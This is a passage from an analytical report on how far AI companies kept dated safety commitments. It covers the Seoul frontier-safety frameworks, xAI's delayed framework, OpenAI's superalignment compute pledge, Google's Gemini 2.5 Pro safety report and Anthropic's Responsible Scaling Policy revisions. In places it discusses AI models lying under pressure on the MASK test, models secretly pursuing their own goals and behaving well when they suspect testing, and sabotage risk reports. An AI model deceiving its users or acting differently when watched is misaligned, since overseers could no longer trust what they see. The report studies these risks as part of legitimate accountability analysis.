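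Other sources use the number differently. Stelling and colleagues write that twelve companies published frameworks following the Seoul summit, which credits the summit with documents that Anthropic and OpenAI had published months before it. Model Republic cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. That count does not distinguish companies that revised an old framework from those that met the deadline with a new one.

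These sources are all correct about which documents exist, but including the late joiners tells us little about whether nine months' notice of a deadline works. Those companies had almost no time between joining and the deadline, and two of them joined with a document ready or nearly ready.

### The Midas Project's report card

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025) announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded the 16 original signatories. Ten had failed to fulfil every component of the commitment publicly. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

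These results look much worse than the table above because the table records only whether a document appeared, while the Midas Project also checked whether it contained what the company had promised. "Failed to fulfil every component" covers both a company that published nothing and one that published a long framework with a single element missing. The press release names Mistral, xAI and Meta as examples, though Mistral had no framework and xAI had a draft full of blanks. Meta had a finished framework, with thresholds and conditions for stopping both development and deployment, according to METR.

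The number of Fs equals the number of original signatories missing from METR's list, so the Fs probably went mostly to companies without a framework. If so, the other four companies that failed had published something inadequate.

METR's checklist records which elements each framework contained, without grading them. In March 2025, METR found capability thresholds in the frameworks of eight of the 16 original signatories, but xAI's were placeholders, which leaves seven. Only six companies had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

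| What the original 16 had published by March 2025 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A framework, including xAI's draft | 10 | 62.5% |
| A framework with thresholds, including xAI's placeholders | 8 | 50% |
| A framework with conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 | 37.5% |

A smaller share of companies met the requirements for a framework's contents, which had no deadline, than the requirement to publish one, which did. Part of the difference is automatic, since a company without a framework cannot have thresholds in it. But Naver and Cohere, which were among the ten companies that did publish, met the deadline with frameworks that had no thresholds. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR notes that it focuses on risks to the company's business customers. These are real harms, but hardly the severe risks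 that the Seoul text describes, for which a company might have to refuse to build a model at all. Stelling and colleagues later gave Cohere's framework a score of 8%, the lowest of the twelve they assessed.

The Midas Project's letter grades deserve less weight than its count of failures. They are one watchdog group's judgement, and the tracker's maker asked readers not to take them too seriously. They also mix compliance with quality, so a company could do everything it promised in Seoul and get a C for doing it unimpressively. Anthropic published its framework 17 months before the deadline and got only a B-, so the grade plainly reflects something other than punctuality.

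Stelling and colleagues also put Anthropic first, which gives the top of the ranking some independent support. Their criticisms overlap with those of the Midas Project, which found the thresholds vague and incomplete at every company. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The companies had agreed in Seoul that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

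### xAI's missed date

xAI had two deadlines, the one in the Seoul text and another that it set for itself.

On 10 February 2025, the first day of the summit, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft Risk Management Framework. The company wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." It did not say the update would be final, and "plan to" is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder, below "will", but the three months ended on a definite date, 10 May 2025.

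The draft named tests that xAI might use but left the thresholds as "X%", giving 15% as an example for a test of practical virology skills and 30% for a test of hacking skills. xAI also listed reference scores showing that the best existing models already reached 35.4% on the virology test and 35% on the hacking test. If the examples had been real thresholds for what a model could do, the leading models would have exceeded them on the day the draft was published. xAI did not make clear whether the thresholds applied before or after safeguards, which would change their meaning.

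xAI also expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development". On the day that the Seoul promise fell due, it therefore covered no model that xAI had built or was building. This is the main reason to score the promise as partly kept in February. One could object that the Seoul text asks for a framework and does not forbid drafts, and that xAI did publish by the summit. But the text also asks for thresholds and an explanation of how the company chose them, and xAI had postponed choosing them to a future version.

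Ten days later xAI (2025) reissued the draft, dated 20 February, with the same three-month deadline for an update. The company had not announced an extension, but the three months ran from publication, so the new date moved the deadline to 20 May. Under the rule that lateness runs from the original date, the deadline is still 10 May.

Both dates passed without an update. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) was still advising xAI to improve its "current draft safety framework". That month the company released Grok 4, then its most advanced model. Nolan (2025) covered the release for Fortune in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Because xAI had missed its deadline, it launched a major model while the policy meant to govern such launches was still a draft.

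xAI (2025) published the new version on 20 August 2025, 102 days after 10 May, or 92 days after 20 May. It was six months late by the Seoul deadline and about three months late by the company's own, which is why accounts of the delay differ.

The August introduction gives no reason for the delay and says only that xAI will "continuously review and adjust" the policy. The Seoul clause on evolving approaches would not have excused the delay, since it does not cover the deadline. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter about two weeks later, pointed out that the promised three months had become six. The post had first been published elsewhere a week earlier, and xAI had not replied to its criticisms by the time it appeared in the newsletter.

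The update replaced the blanks with only two numbers. xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. This test compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, the answer counts as a lie.

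AI Lab Watch objects that a model could pass this test and still be dangerous. The test measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own goals. A model that did might also behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. xAI similarly warns in the same document that a system may change its behaviour if it recognises a testing environment. AI Lab Watch also considers 50% far too lenient, even if the test did measure the right thing.

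About a week after setting the threshold, which had taken six months to write, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had scored 71.9% on MASK, according to Model Republic. The company said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The August policy describes the limit as a criterion for "system deployment", and its statement of the threshold makes no exception for coding, so the more natural reading is that xAI broke it.

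The August version also contains new promises. After each of its two thresholds, xAI wrote that it planned to add more, tied to other tests. It set no deadline for adding them, so nobody could later say that they were overdue. In February, it had given itself three months for an update.

In February, xAI said it "intended" to add security protections that would stop motivated thieves, other than governments, from stealing its model. In August it said it had done so. AI Lab Watch found this implausible, partly because Musk said the following week that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. xAI could have let an outside auditor comment on the claim, but it offered no evidence, so outsiders cannot check whether it has kept the Seoul commitment to secure unreleased models.

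xAI was more punctual with its next revision. xAI (2025) updated the framework on 30 December 2025 and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect two days later. A further version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June 2026.

### After Paris

Mistral and Zhipu missed the Paris summit deadline, and the Seoul text sets no later one. It gives no date by which companies must renew a framework or report on how they have used it, and no consequence for a company that published nothing.

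Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that 27 countries and the EU also set themselves a date, aiming to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the French summit. Shared thresholds would have made the companies' promises much easier to compare, but each company was still using its own at the end of 2025. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is a model that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" one, whereas Anthropic's first threshold is a model that gives significant help to people with basic technical training. A model could plausibly cross Anthropic's threshold and remain below Amazon's.

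There was little official follow-up on the companies. The UK government's page for the commitments was published in May 2024 and shows one update, in February 2025, which added new companies. It does not show which companies had done what they promised. On the day of that update, according to MLex, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a tool through which companies can report on their safety work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google supported it. All five had met the Seoul deadline, so the tool did little about the companies that had missed it.

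METR and other outsiders did most of the checking, and their lists barely changed after the deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, two months before India hosted the next summit. Its list omitted eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies. xAI is the only original signatory known to have caught up after the Paris summit, and it had already started its framework by the deadline and set itself a further date. The companies that had published nothing by February 2025 seem to have abandoned the commitment.

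How companies applied their frameworks is harder to establish. Amazon is one of the better-documented cases. Under its framework, it tests each frontier model before deployment and publishes information about the tests with the launch. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) reports one such evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that outside assessments of whether companies across the industry follow their frameworks are limited, because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

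## Dated promises by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Besides the deadline shared by the Seoul signatories, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set their own, from one month to four years ahead. The companies say they met the short ones. The longest is for OpenAI's promise of computing power for research on controlling very advanced AI, which runs until July 2027, but in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team central to that promise.

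### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it would devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute means processing power, in practice time on specialised chips, and researchers can run few experiments on large models without it. OpenAI also aimed to solve the core technical challenges within the same four years.

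Both promises therefore end on 5 July 2027, but they differ in firmness. OpenAI stated the compute pledge in the present tense, the top rung of Zhu's ladder, and the company alone decides who uses its chips. The solution was only a "goal", which OpenAI called incredibly ambitious and "not guaranteed" to succeed. In a footnote, OpenAI defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety community with evidence and arguments. That test would be hard to apply, because researchers seldom all change their minds by a given day, but few research promises include any test.

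The compute pledge was ambiguous. A source told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

A hypothetical example shows how much these readings differ. Suppose that in July 2023 OpenAI had secured enough chips to supply 100 units of computing a year, and its total supply then doubled each year, to 200, 400 and 800 units.

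| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 supply, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 supply, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| The same total, mostly at the end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 20% of the whole supply as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The largest total is fifteen times the smallest. The words "to date" rule out the last reading, but the mistake is easy to make. In a July 2024 letter to OpenAI, members of the U.S. Senate asked about "20 percent of its computing resources" without limiting this to what the company had secured by 2023. The difference grows over time. Under the second reading, the five units in the final year would be about 0.6% of all the computing resources OpenAI then had.

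The third reading matters most for judging whether OpenAI broke its promise. If most of the compute can come in the final year, OpenAI would not have missed a deadline by giving the team 1% in the first year.

### What the team received

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior staff routinely refused.

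Most of these sources thought the compute shortage had worsened after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike and sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. According to the sources, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. One source, however, said the shortage had existed from the start.

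The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing shares in the company if they spoke openly. But Leike made much the same complaint in public when he resigned in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Sutskever had left two days earlier. OpenAI then disbanded the team, a little over ten months after announcing it, and moved its members, about 25 people, to other work. The team had published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

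According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later found that the team had received only around 1–2% of the compute, far less than a fifth, and on the oldest hardware. The promise would allow about that little in the early years if most of the compute could come later. The figure shows that OpenAI did not treat the team as a priority, but it isn't enough to establish that the company had broken a promise with three years left to run.

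OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but it replied to the senators that summer. It said that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It also said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that OpenAI continued to uphold it.

The original announcement partly supports this defence. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so the 20% was never clearly the team's own. However, the reply loosened the pledge by replacing "four years" with "multi-year", which has no end date, and "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which could include the everyday work of stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful answers. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its efforts on current models. If those efforts count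 towards the 20%, the company might reach it without any new research on superintelligence.

Later evidence about OpenAI's safety work is more about staff than compute. At the trial of Elon Musk's case against the company in 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs its board's safety committee, described several safety groups, including one for alignment. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. This evidence makes it harder to argue that the company gave up on safety research when it closed the team, but it doesn't show how much compute those people use or how much of it goes to the problem named in 2023.

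### Scoring a promise before its date

By the definitions used so far, the compute pledge is not due for another seven months, in July 2027. OpenAI could in theory still devote a very large part of its 2023 compute supply to alignment by then. This might not be expensive, since its chip supply has presumably grown a great deal.

The fulfilment rate seems too generous, though, because it excludes promises that are not yet due. A company can abandon a four-year promise after ten months and keep a clean record for another three years. One remedy is the Toronto coders' rule for multi-year summit promises, which expects an equal share each year. By that rule, OpenAI should have provided 5% by July 2024 and 15% by July 2026. If the team received only 1–2%, the company was behind when it closed the team, unless other groups had used the rest on the same problem. But OpenAI never agreed to an even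 schedule and could fairly object to being marked late on that basis.

OpenAI's commitment on superintelligence alignment has three parts, which are better scored separately. OpenAI disbanded the dedicated team in May 2024. The company-wide compute pledge and the research goal are not yet due. When the compute pledge falls due, outsiders will be able to check it only if OpenAI publishes how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment. Missing the research goal would be weak evidence of bad faith, because OpenAI warned that it might not succeed. The company would have less excuse for missing the compute pledge, which requires no scientific breakthrough.

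### OpenAI's shorter deadlines

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike announced his resignation, OpenAI (2024) made a promise with a much closer date. Its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee, which would spend 90 days, until 26 August, evaluating and developing the company's safety processes, then give its recommendations to the full board. OpenAI said it would publish an update after the board reviewed the recommendations, but gave no date for the update.

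The update, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), came out on 16 September, 111 days after the announcement. The 90-day deadline covered only the committee's review, so the extra three weeks did not make the update late. OpenAI reported that the committee had conducted a 90-day review and made its recommendations, but did not say when the board received them. The dated part therefore counts as kept on time by OpenAI's own account, and the public update as an undated promise kept fairly quickly.

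The review led to one substantial change. OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter, and Altman, one of its four original leaders, was not among the listed members. Together with the full board, the committee could delay the release of a model. The review itself had a deadline, but most of its other recommendations had no dates. OpenAI would "look for more ways" to explain its safety work and "explore more opportunities" for independent testing. It was also evaluating whether to develop a centre where AI companies could share information about security threats.

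OpenAI set dates for some parts of a programme for teenage users and left others open, which allows a closer comparison. The company was under pressure at the time because the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had sued it in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT's warm conversational style encouraged their son's suicide, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025).

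On 2 September, OpenAI promised parental controls "within the next month" in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The controls would let parents link their account to their teenager's, guide how ChatGPT responded, switch off features such as memory and chat history, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) moved the deadline slightly earlier, to the end of September, and added a way to block use at certain hours to the promised controls.

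OpenAI launched parental controls for all ChatGPT users on 29 September, a day before the deadline. The features described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) closely match the promise. Only chat history is doubtful, since the listed controls include memory but no separate switch for past chats. This gap is small enough to rate the promise as "kept on time".

On 16 September, OpenAI announced its other main protection for teenagers, a system to estimate whether a user is under 18, but gave no date for it. By the end of the month it was due "over the coming months". OpenAI began the rollout on 20 January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported for Bloomberg that the European Union would follow in the coming weeks.

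| OpenAI's promise | Time term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of safety processes | 90 days, to 26 August 2024 | Done, by OpenAI's account; no completion date given |
| Public update on that review | None | Published 16 September 2024 |
| Parental controls | Within a month of 2 September 2025 | Launched 29 September 2025 |
| Age prediction | None, then "over the coming months" | Rollout began 20 January 2026 |
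| Connections to trusted contacts | None of its own | Rollout began 7 May 2026 |

The last item was one of four focus areas in a plan that OpenAI previewed on 2 September 2025 for the next 120 days, ending on 31 December. The feature lets an adult choose a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may alert in a crisis. OpenAI released it more than four months after that period ended (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The company still had not missed a deadline, because it had promised only to launch "as many of these improvements as possible" that year, without specifying how many.

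OpenAI also delivered the features it had not set dates for. They took longer, but without a deadline they could not be called late. The company seems to have set dates for the work it was surest of. It had begun building tools for families earlier in the year, before it promised the parental controls, whereas it warned that predicting a user's age "isn't easy to get right". This is what one would expect if companies put dates on work they already expect to finish. The public date may still have helped slightly, perhaps by stopping the launch from slipping into October, but OpenAI's announcements would not show whether it did.

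### Google DeepMind's early-2025 aim

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, set itself a looser deadline of less than a year. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, that the company aimed to have its first framework "fully implemented by early 2025". The framework had three parts: capability thresholds, tests run often enough to give early warning that a model was approaching them, and a plan to reduce the danger when a model set off the warning.

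"Early 2025" has no exact end date, so whether April counts is debatable. The promise can still be scored if the company acts near the start of the year, as Google did. On 4 February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) reported that the company had "implemented the Framework" in the processes it used to evaluate models such as Gemini 2.0.

By its own account, Google met its aim, but its February statement did not say that the framework was "fully" implemented. The 2024 blog post had used that word, while the parallel sentence in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* aimed only to have the framework "implemented". The February statement also concerned the evaluation of models, the second of the framework's three parts, and left unclear how ready the company was to apply the third, the plan for dangerous models. That plan may not be needed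 until a model sets off a warning, so this does not necessarily mean that anything was missing, but outsiders cannot tell whether the implementation was complete or partial.

Google published a second version of the framework, the first of several revisions, on the same day it reported having implemented the first version as promised. This doesn't count against the promise, since the company had expected the framework to evolve. But anyone who then wanted to check the first version in operation would have been examining a document that Google had just replaced.

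### Gemini 2.5 Pro and what counts as a release

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public and described it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no safety report with the model. Google had already promised public reporting several times, including in the White House and Seoul commitments. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that it had also agreed to a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. Under these commitments, reporting is due when a company releases or deploys a model, so the dispute was about whether Google had done that with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

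Google first said, on 2 April, that the report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the model was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said Google releases such models in a limited way and gathers feedback. It had already run safety tests, she said, and would publish the results when the model was ready for full production. But days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

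Google published a short model card, a document describing a model and its tests, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives its length as six pages, while TIME counted eight. By then Google was calling the model a "preview". It called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and said it would publish a fuller report once per model family, when the final version was available. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

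Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group in Washington, thought the thin first card suggested that Google had not finished testing before the release. More innocently, he said, Google might have finished but now preferred to hold back results until every user had the model. Google said it had tested the model beforehand. It also told TIME that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to several external groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but the institute received it only after the release on 25 March.

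On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not release Google from its obligations. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to disclose who the outside testers were and when they tested. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, but it did not address the proposed definition of deployment.

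Whether Google's report was late depends on what counts as a release. If a model is released when the public gets access, Google published its detailed results 34 days after release. If it is released when the company declares it final, Google published them before they were due. The parliamentarians' definition, which is based on public access, fits this case much better, because people face a model's risks when they start using it, whatever the company calls that version. The other definition has some basis, because companies do sometimes run small trials of unfinished products.

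A disputed trigger therefore has much the same effect as a missing date. If the company defines the trigger, its report still has a due date in principle, but the company can postpone it by continuing to label the product a "preview", without needing an extension or having to announce a delay.

Companies can also dispute which models a duty covers. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Yet it promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a report. OpenAI also published its safety report on Deep Research 22 days after launching the tool in February 2025, which was late if the report was due at launch.

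The White House text sets no deadline for reporting after public access, and a fixed one would remove most of the argument. The deadline could fall some time after launch, since testers who must publish on launch day may rush their work. If Google had promised a report within 30 days of public access, anyone could have seen from the dates that its short card was on time and its detailed results were four days late. A separate promise would still have to cover the tests themselves, because a company could start testing on the day of release and still meet a 30-day reporting deadline.

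### Long and short horizons

OpenAI launched its parental controls 27 days after promising them. Its committee had 90 days to complete a review, and Google gave itself roughly eight to ten months to meet its aim. The companies met all three targets, though the public can directly check only the first. OpenAI's four-year pledge was in trouble within its first year.

The short promises also differed from the long one in content. They covered a product feature, a review and an internal process, while the long one came with a research goal that might be beyond anyone. The difficulty of that goal doesn't explain the trouble with the compute, which OpenAI controlled as fully as it did its parental controls. This suggests that the promise's length was part of the explanation, although a single case is weak evidence.

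Kahn's account suggests how this can happen. When a promise falls due within a month, the managers who made it are usually still there and know roughly what else they will need their staff for. OpenAI's managers had to find chips for the Superalignment team every quarter, despite other demands on the same supply, and both of the team's leaders left within a year. With a 2027 deadline, nobody had a reason to grant a particular request in early 2024, because the company could make up the difference later.

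OpenAI could have avoided this by dividing the pledge into yearly amounts. If it had promised a quarter of the compute by July 2024, the first deadline would have come seven weeks after Leike resigned, and the company would have had to show the figures or admit that it had fallen short.

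## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic tied its main safety promises to model capabilities instead of dates. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires stronger protections when a model reaches a certain capability threshold. OpenAI's managers could put off work on a pledge that ran until 2027, whereas one unexpectedly capable model could require Anthropic to meet its promises immediately. The weakness is that Anthropic decides when a model has reached the threshold.

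Anthropic published the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It acted on the first important trigger in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. In February 2026 it removed the most demanding duties before it had declared any of them due. That November it announced that it had met a threshold under the milder rules.

### How a threshold triggers protections

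The RSP groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, the basic level. ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and against model theft by attackers without state backing. Anthropic intended ASL-4 to stop theft by state-backed attackers as well.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes the process in most detail:

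1. Anthropic checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully tested. This means either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements.
2. If so, it runs full tests and tries to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold.
3. If it cannot show this, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold and applies the next level of protection.
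4. If that protection is not ready, it uses temporary measures that give the same assurance. Failing that, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights. It also pauses training of any model at least as capable until its security is good enough.

The argument for this design is that nobody knows when models will gain a given ability. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections 20 months after publishing the policy. A promise to apply them by the end of 2025 would have allowed it to release Claude Opus 4 without them, seven months before the deadline. A deadline in early 2024 would have required the protections for models that Anthropic judged not to need them.

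One part of the process depends on elapsed time. Anthropic had no good measure of how much a model gains from better prompting and further training after its release, so it treated six months of such gains as enough to require new tests.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a model is below the thresholds. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, but they don't need an outsider's agreement. The third step limits their discretion by requiring stronger protections when they are in doubt, as happened with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Obsolete's newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published that day, Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections but applied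 them as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the need.

Nine months later, doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold had less effect. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next research threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The same day, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work. This kept an event-triggered commitment to publish such a report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report was similar in content to the formal safety argument that Anthropic would have had to produce if it had declared the threshold crossed.

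A company can also change what a trigger requires as the trigger approaches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, but it reduced the security the company needed to have in place days later.

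### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would always have a plan for the next level before needing one. *Obsolete* reports that the promise covered both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to those abilities. Both were due before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model.

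When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Obsolete reported that the company's policy still did not define ASL-4, and suggested that Anthropic had abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". An October 2024 revision had changed the levels into sets of increasingly strict safeguards and removed the requirement to define them in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy at the time did include capability thresholds for ASL-4.

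Anthropic was right about the thresholds. Version 2.1, which version 2.2 barely changed, listed two abilities that would call for ASL-4: substantially helping a moderately resourced state to develop weapons of mass destruction, and dramatically speeding up AI progress. But the policy gave little detail about the protections, beyond that they should prevent theft by state-level attackers, and Anthropic promised more "in a future update". Obsolete found none of the warning-sign evaluations that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

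The reply about October 2024 is less convincing. A company cannot keep a promise by later deciding that it is outdated, just as xAI could not extend its deadline by reissuing its draft. Anthropic partly kept the promise, as worded in 2023, when it fell due in May 2025.

By then the company had also set itself an easier deadline. Under version 2.1, it had to define the protections for a threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. The original promise had required it to define them one level earlier, so the revision removed most of the guaranteed time to prepare.

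Anthropic recorded the change in the changelog at the end of version 2.1, as a comment under the Obsolete article points out, but a reader could easily have missed it. Anthropic's web summary of that version mentions a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but not the promise that this commitment replaced.

The immediate danger was probably small, since Anthropic had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-4. But Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and version 3.0 dropped the term from its list of required protections, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research centre. So by February 2026, the company had withdrawn the promise.

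Anthropic also seems to have missed the target date for one of its plans. According to Obsolete, TIME cited the company's general counsel and incorporation documents in reporting that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

### Testing and reporting intervals

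The policy also contains duties that recur on a schedule, which outsiders can check more easily than they can check a threshold.

| Duty | Interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Three months at first, six from October 2024 | One round finished three days late |
| Re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards | At least yearly, under version 2.1 | First due around May 2026, after version 3.0 had replaced that policy |
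| Have an outsider review compliance with the main procedures | About yearly | Cannot be checked from the policy |
| Publish a Risk Report | Three to six months, from February 2026 | Second report on time; next due by mid-February 2027 |

Anthropic itself disclosed the late tests in October 2024, in a review of how well it had followed the policy. It also listed three other lapses, including tests that left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. The company said the three extra days had allowed better tests, and it doubled the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

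A delay of three days in three months is trivial, and a longer interval may well produce better tests, but the new rule was also much harder to break. Version 2.1 required full testing after six months of accumulated improvements and said the work should "ideally" finish within "about a month", so nobody could have said with confidence that Anthropic was late if it finished three days after that.

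The yearly outside review assesses whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to commission the review "on approximately an annual basis" but does not require it to publish the result. The public therefore might not know if Anthropic skipped a review.

Risk Reports are easier to check. In each one, Anthropic must assess the dangers of all its public models and some internal ones, describe its protections, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It published the first with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, so the second was due by 24 August, six months later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated only "August", but Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered it in The Next Web on 15 August, so it came out at least nine days early.

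A second, stricter timing rule requires a report to describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. METR's later review refers to the "July 15th models", which suggests that Anthropic had to publish by 14 August. The Next Web's article appeared on 15 August, which is consistent with Anthropic having met that deadline but doesn't prove it.

The August report, published on schedule, also disclosed a serious lapse in a protection that has no deadline because it should always be running. According to Constantin, Anthropic's filters for bioweapons content had been off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Such filters are a central part of the ASL-3 protections. The reporting schedule may have helped expose the lapse, because each report must cover noteworthy departures from the practices described in the last one. The August report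 also downgraded a verdict that Anthropic had reached in February.

Anthropic went beyond its obligations on outside review of its risk reports. It must obtain a review when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it will "work toward" regular reviews. It acted on that open-ended aim within months, before either condition required a review, by giving METR non-public material for reviews of both reports' sections on automated research. The first, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk was very low.

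### What version 3.0 removed, and why

Before February 2026, Anthropic presented the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would stop if its protections fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that language. It also replaced Anthropic's own promise to protect its models against theft by governments with a recommendation for the whole industry. The ASL-3 protections stayed in force.

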